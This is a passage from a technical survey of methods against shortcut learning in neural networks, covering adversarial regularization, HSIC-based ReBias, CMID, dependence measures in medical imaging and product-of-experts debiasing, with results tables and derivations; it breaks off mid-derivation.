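A year later, Grand and Belinkov (2019), in *Adversarial Regularization for Visual Question Answering*, tested the adversary without the entropy term on Pythia, an implementation of UpDn. They measured accuracy on the shifted test set and on a random held-out tenth of the training data, where the common answers are the same as in training ("in-domain" below). Like Ramakrishnan and colleagues, they used the test set to choose their weights.

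| Training | VQA-CP v1 shifted | VQA-CP v1 in-domain | VQA-CP v2 shifted | VQA-CP v2 in-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37.87 | 65.79 | 38.80 | 67.76 |
| Adversary | 45.69 | 46.94 | 36.33 | 50.63 |
| Adversary, introduced gradually | 44.09 | 46.45 | 42.33 | 56.90 |

Training was unstable. The reversed gradients added noise to the question encoder's updates, and when the adversary's weight exceeded 1, many runs failed because the gradients grew without limit. On VQA-CP v2, no combination of weights beat ordinary training until Grand and Belinkov introduced the adversary gradually. They kept gradient reversal off for the first 2,000 steps, then increased its strength linearly over the next 4,000. This changed the result on the shifted test set from 2.5 points below ordinary training to 3.5 points above it.

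The same schedule did not help on VQA-CP v1, where the shortcut is stronger. There the ordinary model starts to overfit to the common answers after about 2,000 steps, so adding the adversary after that point may be too late.

The in-domain losses are much larger than the gains. On VQA-CP v1, the adversary raised accuracy on the shifted test set by 7.8 points and lowered in-domain accuracy by 18.9. Accuracy also fell after retraining on the original datasets, from 62.7% to 46.3% on VQA v1 and from 63.3% to 51.9% on VQA v2. Ramakrishnan and colleagues had reported losses of only 1–4 points, even without their entropy term. Grand and Belinkov could not explain the discrepancy but suspected differences in implementation. Tuning may explain part of it, since on VQA-CP v1 the settings with the best shifted scores tended to have the worst in-domain scores.

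A breakdown by the opening words of the question shows where the points came from. The accuracies are for the VQA-CP v1 test set:

| Question begins | Answer type | Questions | Ordinary (%) | Adversary (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is there a | Yes/no | 6,501 | 16.75 | 93.41 |
| is this a | Yes/no | 7,177 | 29.70 | 86.27 |
| are the | Yes/no | 5,037 | 24.99 | 87.07 |
| does the | Yes/no | 3,525 | 24.02 | 94.34 |
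| is this | Yes/no | 13,063 | 76.96 | 64.85 |
| how many | Number | 15,917 | 15.90 | 13.01 |
| what color is the | Other | 4,418 | 47.71 | 21.36 |
| what is the | Other | 6,363 | 41.49 | 28.51 |
| what kind of | Other | 3,141 | 51.43 | 35.51 |
| is the | Other | 1,148 | 50.44 | 4.40 |

Across the whole test set, accuracy rose from 42.6% to 77.6% on yes/no questions, fell by one point on number questions, and fell from 42.7% to 27.0% on all other questions.

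Grand and Belinkov took the 77.6% as a sign that the model had learned, to some extent, to answer yes/no questions without relying on the common answer. But in VQA-CP v1, "no" is the answer to about 90% of the training questions that begin "is there a", and the test set reverses this. A model that switched to "yes" would also score very well.

Their figures suggest that something like this happened. The regularised model answered 77.6% of yes/no questions correctly on the reversed test set but only 65.3% in-domain. A model that ignored the common answers should score about the same on both. The drop in accuracy on "is this" questions, where the ordinary model was already doing well, fits the same explanation. The pattern did not appear on VQA-CP v2, where the regularised model was still better in-domain.

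The regularised model's errors on other questions show what its encoder had lost. It answered "beach" when asked what animal was in a picture, and it got the colour of mustard wrong, though general knowledge would have given the answer. Sometimes it picked the most striking thing in the image, such as a parrot's orange feathers or a cat, regardless of the question. Grand and Belinkov concluded that the adversary had made the model favour visual features over linguistic cues that it needed. They suggested regularising mainly the first few words of a question, an early version of the idea that an adversary should leave useful information intact.

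### Adversaries for natural language inference

Inference should suit the method better, since a hypothesis has less legitimate information about its label than a question has about its answer. Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, arrived at the adversarial objective from a different starting point. Instead of predicting the label $y$ from the premise $P$ and hypothesis $H$, they asked how well a model could predict the premise from the hypothesis and the label. Give-away words in the hypothesis are of little use for that, because they mainly reveal the label, which the model already has. By Bayes' rule,

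$$\log p(P \mid y, H) = \log p(y \mid P, H) + \log p(P \mid H) - \log p(y \mid H).$$

They treated $p(P \mid H)$ as a constant, assuming that premise and hypothesis are unrelated when the label is unknown. This is not strictly true of SNLI, whose workers wrote each hypothesis for a particular premise. Dropping the constant leaves the ordinary objective minus the log-probability that a hypothesis-only classifier gives to the correct label. Adding a weight to the second term gives the adversarial objective again.

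A toy dataset shows the method under ideal conditions. Premise and hypothesis each begin with the letter *a* or *b*, and the premise entails the hypothesis exactly when the letters match. In the training data, every entailed hypothesis also ends in *c*, but the test data has no *c*. An ordinary model learned to rely on the *c* and failed on the test data. With an adversary, the score stayed at 50% when the reversed gradient had a weight of 1 or less, and reached 100% at every setting with a weight of 4 or more. In this dataset, the hypothesis without its *c* does not help predict the label, so the encoder can remove everything the adversary uses without hurting performance on the task.

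The gains on real data were modest. Belinkov and colleagues trained InferSent, a recurrent model that encodes the two sentences separately, on SNLI and tested it on twelve other test sets. The adversary improved the score on nine of them, by 6.5 points on a dataset about semantic roles and by at most 2.0 points on each of the other eight. They chose the weights separately for each target, using its development set, so these results relied on some access to the shifted data.

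They also tried an alternative that needs no separate adversary. For a fraction of the training pairs, they replaced the premise with a random one, kept the label, and reversed the gradient that reaches the hypothesis encoder. This penalises the model for predicting the label when the premise cannot help. The results were far more erratic. Accuracy rose by 31.1 points on one dataset, where ordinary training had reached only 25.6%, and by 17.3 on another, but fell on seven of the twelve. The setting that gained 17.3 points lowered accuracy on SNLI itself by almost 50 points. Part of the problem may be that a neutral pair often stays neutral when the premise changes, so the method can penalise a correct answer.

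One of the twelve test sets is SNLI-hard, the SNLI test examples that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong. It has the same style and vocabulary as the training data but fewer give-away words, so a model that has abandoned the shortcut ought to improve on it. Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019), in *On Adversarial Removal of Hypothesis-only Bias in Natural Language Inference*, reported the opposite:

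| Training | SNLI (%) | SNLI-hard (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.22 | 68.02 |
| Hypothesis-only adversary | 83.56 | 66.27 |
| Random premises | 78.30 | 55.60 |

The gap between the two test sets grew from 16.2 points to 17.3 with the adversary and to 22.7 with random premises, when it should have narrowed. Either SNLI-hard still contains shortcuts of its own, or the encoder lost useful information about the hypothesis along with the shortcut.

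Belinkov and colleagues looked at ten words that strongly indicate contradiction in SNLI, such as "sleeping" and "nobody". With one setting of the random-premise method, the model predicted contradiction 43–88% less often than the ordinary model on hypotheses with these words. With another setting, it predicted contradiction up to 86% more often for some of them. The hypothesis-only adversary had no consistent effect, with changes ranging from a 38% decrease to a 19% increase. Each word appeared in only 20 to 108 hypotheses, but the results give little reason to think that the adversary had removed the shortcut. A new classifier trained on the frozen hypothesis encodings also did nearly as well as an ordinary hypothesis-only model.

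### Several adversaries at once

Stacey, Minervini and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding the Hypothesis-Only Bias in Natural Language Inference via Ensemble Adversarial Training*, suspected that one adversary was too few. They trained $n$ hypothesis-only adversaries together, each starting from different random values, with the objective

$$\min_{\text{main}}\; \max_{a_1,\dots,a_n}\;\; (1-\lambda)\,\text{CE}(\hat{y}, y) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{CE}\big(a_i(z_H), y\big),$$

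where $z_H$ is the representation of the hypothesis. After training, they froze the encoder, trained 20 new linear classifiers to predict the label from $z_H$ alone, and recorded the best accuracy among them. They repeated this for encodings of four sizes. Always guessing the most common label gives about 34%.

| Adversaries in training | Size 256 (%) | Size 512 (%) | Size 1,024 (%) | Size 2,048 (%) |
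|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65 | 65 | 66 | 66 |
| 1 | 44 | 52 | 58 | 62 |
| 5 | 42 | 45 | 53 | 58 |
| 10 | 43 | 44 | 52 | 57 |
| 20 | 44 | 44 | 52 | 53 |

One adversary removed most of the recoverable information from an encoding of 256 numbers but very little from an encoding of 2,048, InferSent's usual size. Reaching the lowest accuracy took 5 adversaries at the smallest size, 10 at the middle two and 20 at the largest, where accuracy was still falling. Over ten repetitions, the difference between one adversary and five was statistically significant at every size except 256.

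A likely reason is that a linear adversary uses only a few directions in the space of encodings. The encoder can raise the adversary's loss by moving the give-away information to a direction the adversary is not yet using. The adversary then has to find it again, and a larger space has more directions to move it to. Several adversaries can cover more directions at once.

More adversaries also made the main model less sensitive to the weight $\lambda$. With one adversary, the recoverable information fell noticeably only when $\lambda$ was 0.9 or above, and the main model's accuracy then dropped sharply. With 20 adversaries, its accuracy held up even at the largest weights. Elazar and Goldberg had less success in 2018, when they used adversaries to remove demographic information from encodings of Twitter messages. With more than five adversaries, their model could no longer learn its main task.

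The effect on other datasets is less impressive than the effect on the encodings. Across 13 test sets, including SNLI itself, one adversary raised accuracy by 1.6 points on average and 20 adversaries by 2.5. With 20 adversaries, two datasets that had very low scores under ordinary training gained 12.2 and 13.5 points, while the other eleven gained about 0.6 on average. On SNLI-hard, 20 adversaries gained 1.6 points, which was statistically significant in repeated runs, and one adversary gained 1.1, which was not. Belinkov and colleagues had previously found a loss on SNLI-hard. Subtracting the deficient model's predictions, by contrast, gained 4.2 points on SNLI-hard but lost 3.9 on ordinary SNLI.

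### Why beating one adversary is not enough

An adversary's loss can never fall below $H(Y \mid z_H)$, the loss of the best possible classifier. For any adversary $a$, therefore,

$$I(Y; z_H) \;\ge\; H(Y) - \text{CE}\big(a(z_H), y\big).$$

An adversary that can predict the label from the encoding proves that the encoding contains information about the label, but an adversary's failure doesn't show that this information is absent.

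Suppose that two units of the encoding each take the value $+1$ or $-1$, and that the hypothesis contains a negation exactly when the two values are equal. If all four combinations are equally common, neither unit alone carries information about the negation, and a linear adversary cannot reduce its loss below chance level. A network with one hidden layer can compare the two units and detect every negation, but training against the linear adversary would not penalize this encoding.

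Stacey and colleagues found that real encoders behave in much this way. They trained with linear or non-linear adversaries and then tried to predict the label from the frozen encoding with new classifiers of both kinds:

| Size of $z_H$ | Adversaries in training | New linear classifier (%) | New non-linear classifier (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 5 linear | 44 | 66 |
| 512 | 5 non-linear | 55 | 60 |
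| 2,048 | 10 linear | 56 | 66 |
| 2,048 | 10 non-linear | 61 | 62 |

After training against linear adversaries, a non-linear classifier still reached 66% accuracy, about what a linear classifier gets from an encoder trained without an adversary. The shortcut was still intact in the encoder, but in a form that linear classifiers could not use. Training against non-linear adversaries removed slightly more of what a non-linear classifier can use, but left more that a linear one can use. Stacey and colleagues suggest that more non-linear adversaries may be needed.

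Results measured during training can also give false reassurance, because the encoder changes at every step and an adversary is always learning to read an encoding that is about to change. With one adversary and an encoding of 2,048 numbers, a separate classifier that trained alongside the encoder but sent it no gradient reached 58%. New classifiers trained after the encoder had stopped changing reached 62%.

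Stacey and colleagues argue that if a linear classifier cannot recover the shortcut from an encoding, a main model that applies a linear classifier to the same encoding cannot use the shortcut either. The reasoning is valid, but their results do not fully meet its condition, since a linear classifier still reaches 42–53% on even their best encodings, well above the 34% of a constant guess. The argument also does not cover a main model whose own classifier is non-linear, a case that the reviewer of the question-only adversary had raised two years earlier.

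## Penalising statistical dependence between the two models

An encoder trained against an adversary can keep the shortcut in a form that the adversary cannot use. The alternative is to measure, over a batch of examples, how strongly the main model's representation depends on the deficient model's, and add the result to the main model's loss. A fixed formula can measure this dependence, so no classifier has to learn to find the shortcut. The deficient model is also a separate network, so the main model does not need a layer where the question or hypothesis is still separate from the rest of the input.

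The main example is ReBias, the method for which Bahng and colleagues built their deficient models with small receptive fields.

### The Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion

Representations are long vectors of continuous numbers, so it is impractical to estimate their dependence by counting how often particular values occur together. ReBias uses the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), which compares examples in pairs. A kernel gives each pair a similarity between 0 and 1:

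$$k(u,u') = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert u-u'\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $u$ and $u'$ are a model's representations of the two examples and $\sigma$ sets how close they must be to count as similar. For a batch of $m$ examples, let $K_{ij}$ be the similarity of examples $i$ and $j$ in the main model's representation and $L_{ij}$ their similarity in the deficient model's. Centring these tables, so that every row and column averages zero, gives $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$. The simplest estimate of HSIC is then

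$$\widehat{\text{HSIC}} = \frac{1}{(m-1)^2}\sum_{i,j}\tilde K_{ij}\,\tilde L_{ij}.$$

The estimate is high when both models represent the same pairs as similar. With this kernel, the true HSIC over the whole distribution is zero exactly when the two representations are independent, so it also detects non-linear dependence.

Suppose we have four photographs: a frog in a swamp, a frog against the sky, a bird in a swamp and a bird against the sky. The deficient model groups them by background, with similarity 1 within a group and 0 between groups, so every centred entry is $+\tfrac12$ or $-\tfrac12$. If the main model also groups them by background, all 16 products of corresponding entries are $+\tfrac14$ and the estimate is $4/9$. If it groups them by animal, eight products are $+\tfrac14$ and eight are $-\tfrac14$, so the estimate is zero.

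This works because the batch is balanced. If it contained only frogs in swamps and birds against the sky, grouping by animal and grouping by background would produce the same groups, and the penalty would be 0.44 even for a main model that ignored the background. In heavily skewed data, HSIC therefore also penalises the main model for classifying correctly, and the task loss has to counteract this.

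### Alternating updates

A restricted architecture allows many deficient models, and ReBias penalises resemblance to the one most like the main model. Writing $f$ for the main model and $g$ for the deficient one, the objective is

$$\min_{f}\Big\{\mathcal{L}(f)+\lambda\,\max_{g}\big(\text{HSIC}(f,g)-\lambda_g\,\mathcal{L}(g)\big)\Big\},$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is each model's loss on the task. The last term makes the deficient model keep predicting the label, which it does mainly through the shortcut. For each batch, training makes two updates:

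1. The main model changes its parameters to lower its task loss plus the HSIC penalty.
2. The deficient model changes its parameters to lower its own task loss while *raising* HSIC, so it moves towards whatever the main model now represents.

Bahng and colleagues set both weights to 1 in every experiment. They compared the feature vectors just before each network's final classifier, except in the video experiment, where they compared the output scores to keep training stable. They also used a version of the estimate that leaves out each example's similarity to itself and corrects for the batch size.

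### Orthogonality and different invariances

In one special case, it is possible to say exactly what independence requires of the two models. Suppose both are linear, with weight matrices $W_f$ and $W_g$, and the input follows a normal distribution with covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The outputs are then jointly normal, and jointly normal variables are independent exactly when their covariance is zero. That covariance is

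$$\operatorname{Cov}\big(f(X),g(X)\big)=W_f\,\Sigma\,W_g^{\top}.$$

Independence therefore means that every row of $W_f$ is orthogonal to every row of $W_g$ under the inner product $\langle r,s\rangle_\Sigma = r^{\top}\Sigma s$. If the input features are uncorrelated and the deficient model uses only the shortcut, the main model must give the shortcut zero weight.

If the features are correlated, as they are whenever there is a shortcut to take, the same result implies that a main model completely independent of the deficient one can still use the shortcut. Let the shortcut $B$ and the signal $S$ each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and let the deficient model output $B$. The only linear outputs independent of it are multiples of $S-0.9B$. The main model would then use the shortcut with the opposite sign, and the $0.9B$ term would become noise once the correlation disappeared. This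 is another reason to use HSIC as a penalty rather than a strict constraint.

Bahng and colleagues have no such theorem for non-linear networks, but they describe how the penalty acts on pairs of examples so that the two models learn to ignore different kinds of change in the input. The main model can lower HSIC by separating a pair that the deficient model represents as more similar than average, or by moving together a pair that the deficient model separates. For example, a texture model gives similar representations to two different animals in the same swamp, so the penalty makes the main model distinguish them. The penalty also makes the main model treat a frog in a swamp and a frog in a desert alike, because the texture model represents them differently.

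In a toy experiment, each training example had two numbers, a shortcut and a signal, and both predicted its class perfectly. An ordinary network reached 55% accuracy on test data where the shortcut was uninformative. With ReBias and a deficient model that received only the shortcut, accuracy rose to 89%. Nothing in the training data distinguished the two cues, so the improvement came entirely from the designer's choice of what to give the deficient model.

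### ReBias on digits, photographs and video

Biased MNIST consists of handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. Each digit has its own colour, which appears in 99–99.9% of its training images, and the test images have random colours. The main model's filters cover 7×7 pixels and the deficient model's cover one pixel, so the deficient model can detect colour but not shape.

Bahng and colleagues compared ReBias with three other methods. RUBi and Learned-Mixin use the deficient model's predictions directly, and HEX removes texture features by projection. Chakraborty and Das (2021), in *RC2020 Report*, repeated the experiment independently with the published code. The table gives accuracy (%) on the randomly coloured test images, where chance is 10%:

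| Training images with the usual colour | Ordinary | HEX | Learned-Mixin | RUBi | ReBias | Ordinary, repeated | ReBias, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 10.4 | 10.8 | 12.1 | 13.7 | 22.7 | 10.2 | 21.1 |
| 99.7% | 33.4 | 16.6 | 50.2 | 43.0 | 64.2 | 48.6 | 62.0 |
| 99.5% | 72.1 | 19.7 | 78.2 | 90.4 | 76.0 | 73.0 | 75.8 |
| 99.0% | 89.1 | 24.7 | 88.3 | 93.6 | 88.1 | 88.1 | 87.6 |

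ReBias helps most when almost no training images contradict the shortcut, because an ordinary network learns most of what it needs about shape when even 1% do. At a correlation of 99.7%, ReBias's accuracy climbed above 60% during training as HSIC fell, but at 99.0% it was slightly worse than ordinary training in both studies. Chakraborty and Das also tested weaker correlations, from 98% down to 85%, and ordinary training stayed 0.1–0.3 points ahead.

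ReBias has the best average in the table, at 62.7% against 60.2% for RUBi, but this ranking is fragile. In the original experiment, RUBi scored 90.4% at the 99.5% setting, 14 points ahead of ReBias. In the repetition, it scored only 65.8% there. Chakraborty and Das describe their results as within 1% of the originals, but that is true of only two of the four ReBias scores and none of RUBi's. Changing the optimiser also raised ReBias's average by 6 points, more than twice its lead over RUBi.

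ReBias kept its accuracy at 100% on images with the usual colours. Learned-Mixin's accuracy on these images fell to an average of 15.2%, which suggests it had learned to avoid the digit that the colour indicated.

For photographs, Bahng and colleagues trained on nine groups of ImageNet objects and gave unusual combinations of texture and object extra weight in one of the tests. They also used ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that mislead standard classifiers, and ImageNet-C, which adds blur, noise and similar distortions. For video, they trained on ten actions from Kinetics and tested on Mimetics, in which mime artists perform the same actions without the usual objects or settings. All scores are accuracies (%):

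| Training | Nine groups, ordinary test | Unusual textures weighted up | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-C | Kinetics | Mimetics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.8 | 88.8 | 24.9 | 54.2 | 54.5 | 18.9 |
| Artificially restyled images | 88.4 | 86.6 | 24.6 | 61.1 | – | – |
| Learned-Mixin | 64.1 | 62.7 | 15.0 | 27.5 | 12.3 | 11.4 |
| RUBi | 90.5 | 88.6 | 27.7 | 53.7 | 22.4 | 13.4 |
| ReBias | 91.9 | 90.5 | 29.6 | 57.5 | 55.8 | 22.4 |

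ReBias beat ordinary training in every column. The most convincing gains are 4.7 points on ImageNet-A and 3.5 points on Mimetics, where the standard errors are at most 1.6 points. The 1.7-point gain on unusual textures equals ReBias's standard error.

It is less clear whether ReBias made the photograph model rely less on texture. Bahng and colleagues separated the classes in which one texture dominates from the rest. The ordinary network scored 90.6% on the texture-dominated classes and 86.3% on the others, a gap they attribute to texture. With ReBias, the scores were 94.8% and 90.4%, so accuracy rose by about four points in both groups and the gap stayed about the same. This comparison therefore gives no evidence that the network improved by relying less on texture.

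Chakraborty and Das could not reproduce the ImageNet results. Their graphics card had too little memory for batches of 128, so they used batches of 16, and ReBias's gradients exploded after the first pass through the data. Accumulating gradients over eight small batches did not help. Bahng and colleagues confirmed to them that HSIC needs large batches. It needs them because it compares examples within a batch, and a batch of 128 contains 8,128 pairs, while eight batches of 16 contain only 960 in total.

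But HSIC cannot explain the whole failure. In the repetition, the deficient model on its own scored 0% on the texture test, and the ordinary network scored 5.9% on ImageNet-A instead of 24.9%. Neither uses HSIC, so something else in the setup must also have differed.

### Conditional mutual information with a frozen simple model

Vasudeva, Shahabi and Sharan (2024), in *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in Deep Learning for Improved OOD Generalization and Robustness*, proposed a method that avoids both the moving opponent and the penalty for being right. The method, CMID, has two stages. The first trains a simple model on the ordinary labels and freezes it. The second trains the main model with the loss

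$$\mathcal{L}(M)+\lambda\,\hat I(M;M_s\mid Y),$$

where $M$ and $M_s$ are the answers of the main model and the simple model. Because the penalty is *conditional* mutual information, the two models may agree as far as the correct label $Y$ explains their agreement.

CMID assumes that shortcuts are simpler than the task. Vasudeva and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, a set of images in which water birds usually appear against water and land birds against land. A small convolutional network identified the background with 78.4% accuracy but the type of bird with only 60.4%. When they trained the same network to identify the birds in the combined images, it scored 93.3% on the training data and 54.9% on test data with balanced backgrounds, so it had mostly learned the background.

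**The estimator.** Conditional mutual information is easy to calculate from yes-or-no answers by counting how often each combination occurs within each label. But counts change in jumps, so they provide no useful gradient. Vasudeva and colleagues therefore replaced each hard answer with a smooth one. If a model gives "yes" the probability $p$, it counts as

$$\phi_1(p)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-T(p-0.5)}}$$

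of a "yes" and as $\phi_0(p)=1-\phi_1(p)$ of a "no". With $T=12.5$, the value in their experiments on coloured digits, a probability of 0.9 counts as 0.99 of a "yes" and a probability of 0.6 as 0.78. The estimated frequency of a combination of answers $m$ and $m'$ among the $n_y$ examples with label $y$ is

$$\hat p(m,m'\mid y)=\frac{1}{n_y}\sum_{i:\,y_i=y}\phi_m\big(M(x_i)\big)\,\phi_{m'}\big(M_s(x_i)\big).$$

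The formula for conditional mutual information then gives the penalty. To check the penalty, Vasudeva and colleagues also measured conditional mutual information with hard answers, and it fell during training with CMID and rose during ordinary training.

Smoothing also matters when the shortcut predicts every training label. The simple model then gives the same hard answer for every example with a given label, so these answers carry no information beyond the label and a penalty based on them would be zero. The penalty can act only on differences in confidence.

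The estimator is fast, taking about 20 milliseconds per batch of 64 with ten classes and 24 milliseconds with 200. But a label with only one example in the batch contributes nothing to the penalty, because dependence cannot be estimated from a single example. With 200 classes and 64 examples, most of the penalty would be lost, so CMID also needs batches that are large relative to the number of classes.

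Vasudeva and colleagues proved a theorem for a linear model with squared error. The label is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. Each of the $d$ task features is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma_t$ around a mean that depends on the label. One shortcut feature, with standard deviation $\sigma_s$, follows an attribute that usually but not always matches the label. Given the label, all the features are independent. The simple model is limited to one feature, and it uses the shortcut if the shortcut has a higher signal-to-noise ratio than any task feature.

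The main model may use all the features, but its conditional mutual information with the simple model must not exceed $\tfrac12\log(1+c^2)$. Given the label, the two models share information only through the weight $w_s$ that the main model puts on the shortcut. For normal variables, the limit becomes

$$\frac{|w_s|\,\sigma_s}{\lVert w_t\rVert\,\sigma_t}\le c,$$

where $w_t$ is the vector of weights on the task features. If ordinary training already satisfies this, the constraint changes nothing. Otherwise, the solution lies exactly at the limit, and each task weight $w_i$ satisfies

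$$\frac{|w_i|}{|w_s|}=\frac{\sigma_s}{c\sqrt d\,\sigma_t}.$$

With one task feature, $\sigma_s=0.5$, $\sigma_t=1.5$ and $c=0.01$, the task feature receives about 33 times the weight of the shortcut. The shortcut's weight approaches zero as $c$ does.

The proof treats the shortcut feature as normally distributed given the label, but in the model as stated it is a mixture of two normal distributions, because the attribute sometimes contradicts the label. The derived ratio is therefore only approximate. The limiting result still holds, since any weight on the shortcut would create some dependence. A second theorem shows that CMID finds the best predictor that holds in all environments, but it assumes most of what one would want to prove, namely that the simple model captures only features whose link to the label varies between environments.

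**Results.** The next table compares CMID with ordinary training and with Just Train Twice, which gives extra weight to the training examples that a first model gets wrong. In the first four rows, the shortcut reverses or the data come from a new source. The last four give accuracy on the worst-performing combination of label and shortcut. All figures are percentages:

| Test | Ordinary | Just Train Twice | CMID |
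|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, colour reversed | 16.4 | 64.6 | 68.9 |
| Digits, colour and corner patch reversed | 14.0 | 56.2 | 59.4 |
| Tumour tissue, new hospital | 66.5 | 78.0 | 77.9 |
| Income, link to race and sex reversed | 31.1 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Waterbirds | 72.6 | 86.7 | 84.3 |
| CelebA, hair colour | 47.2 | 81.1 | 75.3 |
| MultiNLI | 67.9 | 72.6 | 71.5 |
| CivilComments, toxic language | 57.4 | 69.3 | 74.8 |

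CMID beats ordinary training on every test and is about level with Just Train Twice, though each is clearly ahead on some tests. On the digits with reversed colours, it comes close to 75%, which is the best possible score because a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong. But average accuracy falls from 97.3% to 88.6% on Waterbirds and from 92.6% to 84.2% on CivilComments. The worst-group results also depended on a validation set with labelled groups, which Vasudeva and colleagues used to choose between models.

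The CMID paper regards CelebA as a failure and attributes it to the two cues being similarly complex. A small network predicts the person's sex, which is the shortcut, with 88.3% accuracy and hair colour with 84.3%, so a penalty based on simplicity cannot distinguish them. This would explain why CMID does worse than Just Train Twice, but not why it gains 28 points over ordinary training. A simple model can apparently be useful without isolating the shortcut.

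The size of the simple model still matters. On Waterbirds, the small convolutional network worked better than a linear classifier, which could not recognise the backgrounds, or a deep network, which also learned about the birds. Even using deep networks as the simple model gave better worst-group accuracy than ordinary training.

### Cost, batch size and stability

Two medical-imaging benchmarks compare several dependence measures under the same conditions, but they use a labelled confounder, such as the patient's sex, and no deficient model. The encoder's output has two parts, $z_1$ for the diagnosis and $z_2$ for the confounder. Each part predicts its own label, and the penalty measures how far the two parts depend on each other. The results are evidence about how the measures behave in training, but they don't test how well a deficient model captures an unlabelled shortcut.

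Müller, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Dependence Measures to Prevent Shortcut Learning in Medical Imaging*, tested an adversary and two measures. One is the mutual information neural estimator (MINE), which trains an extra network $T$ to raise a lower bound on mutual information:

$$I(z_1;z_2)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{joint}}\big[T(z_1,z_2)\big]-\log\mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled}}\big[e^{T(z_1,z_2)}\big].$$

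The first average uses real pairs of $z_1$ and $z_2$, and the second uses pairs from unrelated images. The other measure, distance correlation, resembles HSIC but compares centred tables of distances instead of similarities. It also needs no extra network, and its true value is zero only when $z_1$ and $z_2$ are independent.

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) adds retinal scans and another measure, maximum mean discrepancy. It also tests rebalancing, which repeats the rarer combinations of label and confounder until all are equally common. Label and confounder matched in 95% of the training images. The first three columns of scores give the area under the ROC curve (%) on test data where label and confounder matched in only 5% of the images; random guessing scores 50. The last column shows how accurately a new classifier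 recovered the patient's sex from the diagnosis part $z_1$, on test data where sex and diagnosis were uncorrelated. The ideal accuracy is 50%.

| Method | Digits | Chest X-rays | Retinal scans | Sex recovered from X-ray $z_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88 | 46 | 74 | 85 |
| Rebalancing alone | 97 | 84 | 90 | 67 |
| Adversary | 96 | 64 | 93 | 69 |
| Distance correlation | 92 | 49 | 88 | 76 |
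| Distance correlation, rebalanced | 98 | 85 | 98 | 54 |
| MINE | 98 | 85 | 97 | 52 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 91 | 49 | 82 | 82 |

MINE was the most reliable measure on its own, as it had been in 2024, but it needs by far the most computation. After each update of the encoder, its estimator network trains on $N_B-1$ further batches, so training takes $N_B$ times as many epochs. $N_B$ is probably the number of batches in an epoch, which would mean more than 200 times as many epochs for the X-rays used in 2024. Like an adversary, the estimator has to be retrained as the encoder changes.

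Distance correlation is quick to compute but did little for the X-rays until Müller and Berens rebalanced the data. The batches contained only 50 X-rays, compared with 900 digits and 256 retinal scans, but batch size cannot be the whole explanation, because the same measure worked well on rebalanced batches of 50. A likelier cause is that the penalty conflicts with the task. When two balanced labels match 95% of the time, even perfectly separated parts share about 0.71 bits, because each has to encode its own label. Rebalancing removes this legitimate dependence, so the penalty acts only on the rest, much as conditioning on the label does in CMID.

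Maximum mean discrepancy performed poorly because it measures whether $z_1$ and $z_2$ have the same distribution, not whether they are independent. If $z_2$ were an exact copy of $z_1$, the discrepancy would be zero even though the dependence would be as large as possible. With rebalanced digits, a new classifier recovered the confounder from $z_1$ with 98% accuracy after training with this penalty, compared with 80% after ordinary training.

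Neither benchmark includes HSIC or HEX. HEX does not train a deficient model at all. It describes an image's texture with a neural version of the grey-level co-occurrence matrix, a table of how often pairs of brightness levels occur next to each other, and projects these features out of the main model's representation. For a batch with representations $Z$ and texture features $F$, a standard linear projection is

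$$Z' = Z - F\,(F^{\top}F)^{-1}F^{\top}Z.$$

This removes everything in $Z$ that a linear function of $F$ can predict, but non-linear dependence can remain. It needs no adversary or penalty weight, though the inverse exists only if the batch has at least as many examples as texture features. HEX also removes only what its texture description captures. Bahng and colleagues attribute its average accuracy of 18.0% on Biased MNIST, where the shortcut is colour, to this limitation. Its accuracy on images with the usual colours also fell, to 74.1%.

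The practical demands of the methods differ as follows:

| Method | Extra training | Batch sizes used | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSIC in ReBias | Deficient model, updated with every batch | 128–256 | Gradients exploded at 16 |
| Conditional mutual information in CMID | Simple model, trained once | 64 for digits | Needs several examples per label |
| MINE | Estimator network, many updates per encoder update | 50–900 | Training time |
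| Distance correlation | None | 50–900 | Weak on strongly correlated labels |

Vasudeva and colleagues report one direct comparison, on digits whose colour matched the label in 95% of the training images. ReBias reached 96.96% on test images with unrelated colours, CMID 87.12% and HEX 74.62%. They attribute ReBias's lead to its focus on texture and colour. However, they give no score for ordinary training, and Chakraborty and Das found that an ordinary network reached 96.87% on Biased MNIST at the same level of correlation. ReBias's lead may therefore be due as much to the network or the version of the dataset as to the penalty.

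## Subtracting the deficient model's predictions

Adversaries and dependence penalties act on the main model's representation, while another group of methods acts on its predictions. During training, these methods combine the main model's predictions with the deficient model's, so repeating what the deficient model already predicts does little to lower the loss. After training, the main model makes predictions on its own.

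The simplest combination is a *product of experts*, which multiplies the two models' probabilities for each label. Two groups applied it to shortcuts at about the same time: Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, and He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*. If the main model gives label $k$ the probability $p_k$ and the deficient model gives it $b_k$, the combined prediction is

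$$\hat p_k=\frac{p_k\,b_k}{\sum_j p_j\,b_j}.$$

The mixed-capacity ensemble combines its two models in the same way, by adding log-probabilities and renormalising. In both methods, training lowers the cross-entropy of $\hat p$, but here it changes only the main model, because the deficient model is already trained and frozen. The main model therefore has to learn what the deficient model's prediction lacks. He et al. call this *residual fitting*, after the statistical term for what a model leaves unexplained.

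### Deriving the product

Clark and colleagues justify the product with one assumption. Let $x_B$ be the shortcut and $x_R$ the rest of the input, and assume that the two are independent given the label $y$. Then

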